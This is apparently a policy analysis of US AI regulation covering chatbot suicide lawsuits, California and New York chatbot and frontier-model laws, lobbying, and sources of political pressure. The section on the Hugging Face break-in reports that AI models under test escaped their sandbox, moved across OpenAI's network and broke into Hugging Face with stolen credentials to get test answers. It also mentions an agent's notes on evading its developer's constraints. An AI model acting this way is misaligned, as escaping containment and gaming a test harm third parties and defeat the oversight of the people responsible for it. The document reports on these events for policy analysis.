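In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

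Garcia could bring the case partly because a chatbot generates its own replies. Section 230, which defeated Matthew Herrick's case against Grindr, covers only what users post, so a company whose software writes the replies has a much weaker claim to its protection. Existing law therefore gave these families a company they could sue.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the conversations continued. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls about a month after the suit.

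Officials moved quickly that autumn. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The study could lead to a prosecution but imposed no rule. Five days later Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. He and his Delaware counterpart also sent the company a joint letter about children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. After talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Bonta said he was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

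Two California bills reached Governor Newsom in October. SB 243, which Garcia supported, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide and to remind known minors to take a break every three hours. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support when amendments weakened the bill. It preferred AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) quotes AB 1064 as calling unprotected use by children "a reckless social experiment". Technology trade groups campaigned against AB 1064. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying it might end up barring minors from chatbots altogether.

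Common Sense then proposed to put the question to California's voters. OpenAI filed a rival proposal, and in January 2026 the two merged their texts. In September Newsom signed SB 1119, a stronger chatbot law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act can be liable. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). A picture accompanying Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam's mother, Maria, at the event for the new laws, sitting between two legislators and holding his photograph.

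New York went further in October with a law that bars chatbots from pretending to children that they are human, encouraging children to harm themselves or having lewd conversations with them. LaCasse lists 12 categories of banned features, including these three, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to check users' ages.

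OpenAI's support makes SB 1119 a poor test of whether legislators will overrule developers when no incumbent is helping. But the company was facing juries in several cases and had reason to fear that voters would pass a harsher measure. A firm in that position may back a rule it would have fought two years earlier. So the families probably had more influence than a group their size would usually have, even though the law passed with OpenAI's consent.

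Legislators had much less evidence about how dangerous chatbots are overall. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If users die by suicide at the world rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 would do so each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered that risk by 1 per cent, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Lawsuits cannot show which is happening, because they cover only deaths in which a family found the transcript.

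### Who wrote and who fought the frontier bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Dean Ball criticised, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down completely. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, points out a flaw in using both thresholds together. Analysts expected the cost of a run of that size to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If it fell at a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million in about 16 months, and new models of that size would no longer be covered. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold.

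An early draft of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024 under pressure from technology firms and trade associations. Newsom then complained in his veto message that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, a gap the removed clause had addressed.

| Measure | Who pressed for it | Who resisted it | Result |
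|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener; the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode and Economic Security California Action | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Wiener; Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project; later Anthropic | Trade groups; OpenAI preferred federal or European rules | Signed after softening |
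| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes; safety groups | Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups | Signed after softening |
| White House Accord, 2026 | President Trump and the companies | No signatory | Voluntary |

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendation for more transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and leave employees free to report dangers. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

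Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and so scores 0 for rule strength. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

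Anthropic was also circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web, under the bill the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

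The companies also spent money in the 2026 midterm elections, on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that the issue of AI decided few races outside some local ones. Democrats had a very good year, so a group's winning record reflects its choice of candidates as much as its influence.

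### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved between machines in OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, the models inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

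SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Its drafters had a much worse event in mind than the first serious incident turned out to be. Wiener told KQED he still thinks the law is strong.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may have kept quiet. If public knowledge of an incident would cost a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, and a concealed incident had a one-in-five chance of coming out, concealment would cost $20 million on average, plus a fifth of any fine for hiding it. Disclosure would be cheaper only if that fine exceeded $400 million, and SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. A cover-up can cost far more than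 the fine, as it did for Cruise, but a company that expects disclosure to bring lawsuits has a reason to risk it.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests. Their letter also lists earlier warnings, including notes in which an agent explained how to get free of OpenAI's constraints (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Later that month the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

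Of the five steps that led to the 1938 drug law, the break-in case had the event, heavy coverage, a company to blame and several proposals ready, but Congress did not get to a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for action on their existing bill to have the government evaluate AI systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before a recess lasting until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that more bills followed on 1 October, including one that would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents.

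In September Newsom signed two California AI bills. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Both bills were introduced in 2025, before the break-in, so it may have helped them pass but did not prompt them. Neither includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

The break-in also led California to sue OpenAI. In the suit, filed on 16 November, Bonta argues that the company misled the public about safety and that its development of dangerous models was a public nuisance, a legal claim for conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company surrender any profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles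 it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, and also a good argument for a rule covering every lab, which a suit against one company cannot create.

The break-in was a weaker shock than the elixir deaths or the *Moselle*. It injured nobody, and the victim was a technology company that had already dealt with the problem. It has led to investigations, bills and a lawsuit, and may lead to a federal law, but so far it has not raised the score of any rule on frontier models by a whole step.

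### What each source of pressure can do

| Source | Main resource | What it has won | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved families and their lawyers | Sympathy, transcripts, claims for damages | Chatbot laws; settlements | Needs a named victim; settlements set no precedent |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and consumer law already in force | Lawsuits; company promises | Slow; follows elections and headlines |
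| Donor-funded policy groups | Expert staff and draft bills | SB 53, RAISE | Few voters and few donors |
| Employees | Inside knowledge | Whistleblower protection; revived bills | A resignation makes news once |
| Insurers | Price of cover, or refusal | No AI safety law | Can exclude AI and walk away |
| Security agencies | Secret evidence, testing, contracts | Voluntary testing | Secrecy; they are also customers |
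| Unions outside their trade | Members and votes | Support for others' bills | Low priority beside jobs |
| AI companies | Money, expertise, access | Softer bills; the Accord | Self-interest |

Families get round Olson's collective action problem by using lawyers who take a share of the winnings. If a suit over a death has a 30 per cent chance of winning $10 million, a lawyer who takes a third can expect about $1 million, so spending $400,000 on the case makes sense even if the family has no money. If 2,000 users each lost $500 worth of time to dependence on a chatbot, a suit for their combined $1 million loss would bring the lawyer an expected $100,000 at the same odds and share. Lawyers paid this way therefore have reason to take cases over deaths but not over smaller harms that many people share, unless the law sets a fixed sum for each violation, as SB 243 does.

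Lawyers can also keep pressing an issue after the first family has left the news. Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that helped bring both the Garcia and Raine cases, does roughly for chatbot victims what Nader's Center for Auto Safety did for car owners. In October it announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

State attorneys general can sue AI developers without a new statute. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The alleged harms range from suicide to bad tax advice, and Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.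 All eight mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety. That charge fits existing consumer law, but it would be harder to bring against a developer that promised nothing about safety.

The attorneys general have interests too. Most run for election, and suing a disliked company is good publicity. Bonta, the California Attorney General, says he lobbied against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have reduced his powers and which the Senate struck out in 2025. But concern about AI has crossed party lines. Bonta is a Democrat, and all fifteen attorneys general who signed the August letter were Republicans.

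Employees have information that outsiders lack, and one resignation seems to have moved senators who had known about the break-in for seven weeks. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the resignation was the main reason for a safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. The bill's supporters hoped to introduce it within days and pass it before the midterms, but it did not pass. Employees who stay usually own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

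Insurers have the money and organisation to press for safety rules, and a reason to do so when they have to pay for the harm. But they have no need to reduce a risk they can refuse to cover, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers would have more reason to press for safety if the law required frontier developers to carry cover, since they would then have to inspect what they were insuring.

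Security agencies can test models against secrets that outsiders may not see. In August the White House described a voluntary security framework to a few companies without publishing it. More than two dozen advocacy groups from the left and right asked for the details, LaCasse reports, and another group sued for them. The secrecy makes it hard to know whether the agencies are asking much of the companies. The agencies also want to use the models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a case in which a security department pressed for fewer restrictions.

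Unions sometimes support bills that do nothing for their members' jobs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes that would not have protected acting jobs. Actors had struck over AI the year before, so the union already had staff and public attention it could use. This kind of support takes a union little effort, which is also why a union is unlikely to put much into it when its own contract is at stake.

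### Are the safety groups or the labs the new bootleggers?

The charge differs between companies and charities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Yandle suspected that the companies that asked for licensing in 2023 were doing the same, and that smaller rivals would lose out.

In his post about the "hoax", Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Yandle's theory implies that they never have, and that they ask for rules they expect to survive. But the bills' terms don't fit a plan to exclude small rivals. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million, and SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups still opposed SB 1047, partly because they build on models that larger firms release,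 and more than 140 of them signed a letter against it.

A better-supported version of the charge is that the labs want weak rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety research itself to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards. Amodei, for example, cited the immaturity of AI testing as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" when he commented on SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then urged Congress in September 2026 to pass mandatory national requirements. By then it had to answer for the break-in and comply with a growing number of state laws. Anthropic's leaked bill also fits this version, because it would have made it hard to block a model and overridden some state laws.

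Critics of the charities point to their donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder of AI safety work and distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was behind its own critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

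These ties justify asking questions, but the groups do not behave like Anthropic's agents. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking for it to be weakened, and safety advocates attacked Anthropic's own bill in 2026. The industry has also had far more lobbyists. Meta alone had thirty working on AI, according to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay by a self-described member of the safety community. Bootleggers profit when the law passes, but most people who work for these groups would earn more at an AI company.

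Dependence on a few donors is a more serious weakness than hidden profit. A donor can lose interest, and a group with no members cannot threaten a legislator with votes. Policy won through officials alone is also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety test results to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Does opposition to data centres help?

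People who live near data centres have organised, and they usually win. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) covers 41 measures in ten states in November, nearly all of which went against the industry. Residents have advantages over chatbot users because they live close together, know who is affected and can vote against a particular building.

People who live near data centres complain mostly about electricity bills and water and air pollution, and the rules they win address those complaints. A limit on a gas turbine's exhaust is a safety rule, but it protects neighbours from the turbine and applies equally whether the computers are training a dangerous model or storing photographs. A developer that loses in one county can usually build in another. Delay could slow all AI development a little, but none of these measures requires anyone to test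 a model, so they score 0 as rules on AI hazards. They may matter indirectly if legislators learn that voters will punish them for siding with AI companies.

### Scoring the two cases

| | Companion chatbots | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | Unknown; lawsuits over individual deaths, no estimate of the net effect | Unknown; California's attorney general cites 80 known incidents |
| Worst plausible case | Suicides or violence among many users | Mass deaths or loss of control over AI systems |
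| People exposed | Many millions, including children | Potentially everyone |
| Organised opposition | None from a displaced trade; families and charities | None from a displaced trade; safety groups and some employees |
| Rule strength | 2 in California; 4 in New York for banned features offered to minors, from 2027; 0 federally | 1 in California, and in New York from 2027; 2 in the EU; 0 federally |

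The figure of 80 comes from the Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) and is a count, not a rate.

OpenAI supplies both chatbots and frontier models, and neither product threatens an organised trade that would oppose it. Trade opposition and the supplier's political strength are therefore much the same for both, so neither factor can easily explain the difference in American rules. The hazard can't easily explain it either, at least if the worst case counts for much, because the stricter rules cover chatbots, whose worst case is far smaller. Chatbots had victims whose parents could testify, which fits the alarm and advocate views. But the rules also differ in their cost to OpenAI. Limiting how long teenagers can chat takes away a small share of its revenue, while a rule that held back a frontier model could delay its main product, so the company had much more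 reason to fight the second.

The EU's score is the best evidence that a strict rule can come before a disaster. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. Legislators adopted it two years before the break-in. According to Transformer, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act, and Mistral, a French developer with close ties to President Macron, nearly defeated it. However, organisations of European writers and musicians, who stood to lose income, lobbied for the copyright duties in the same chapter of the law.
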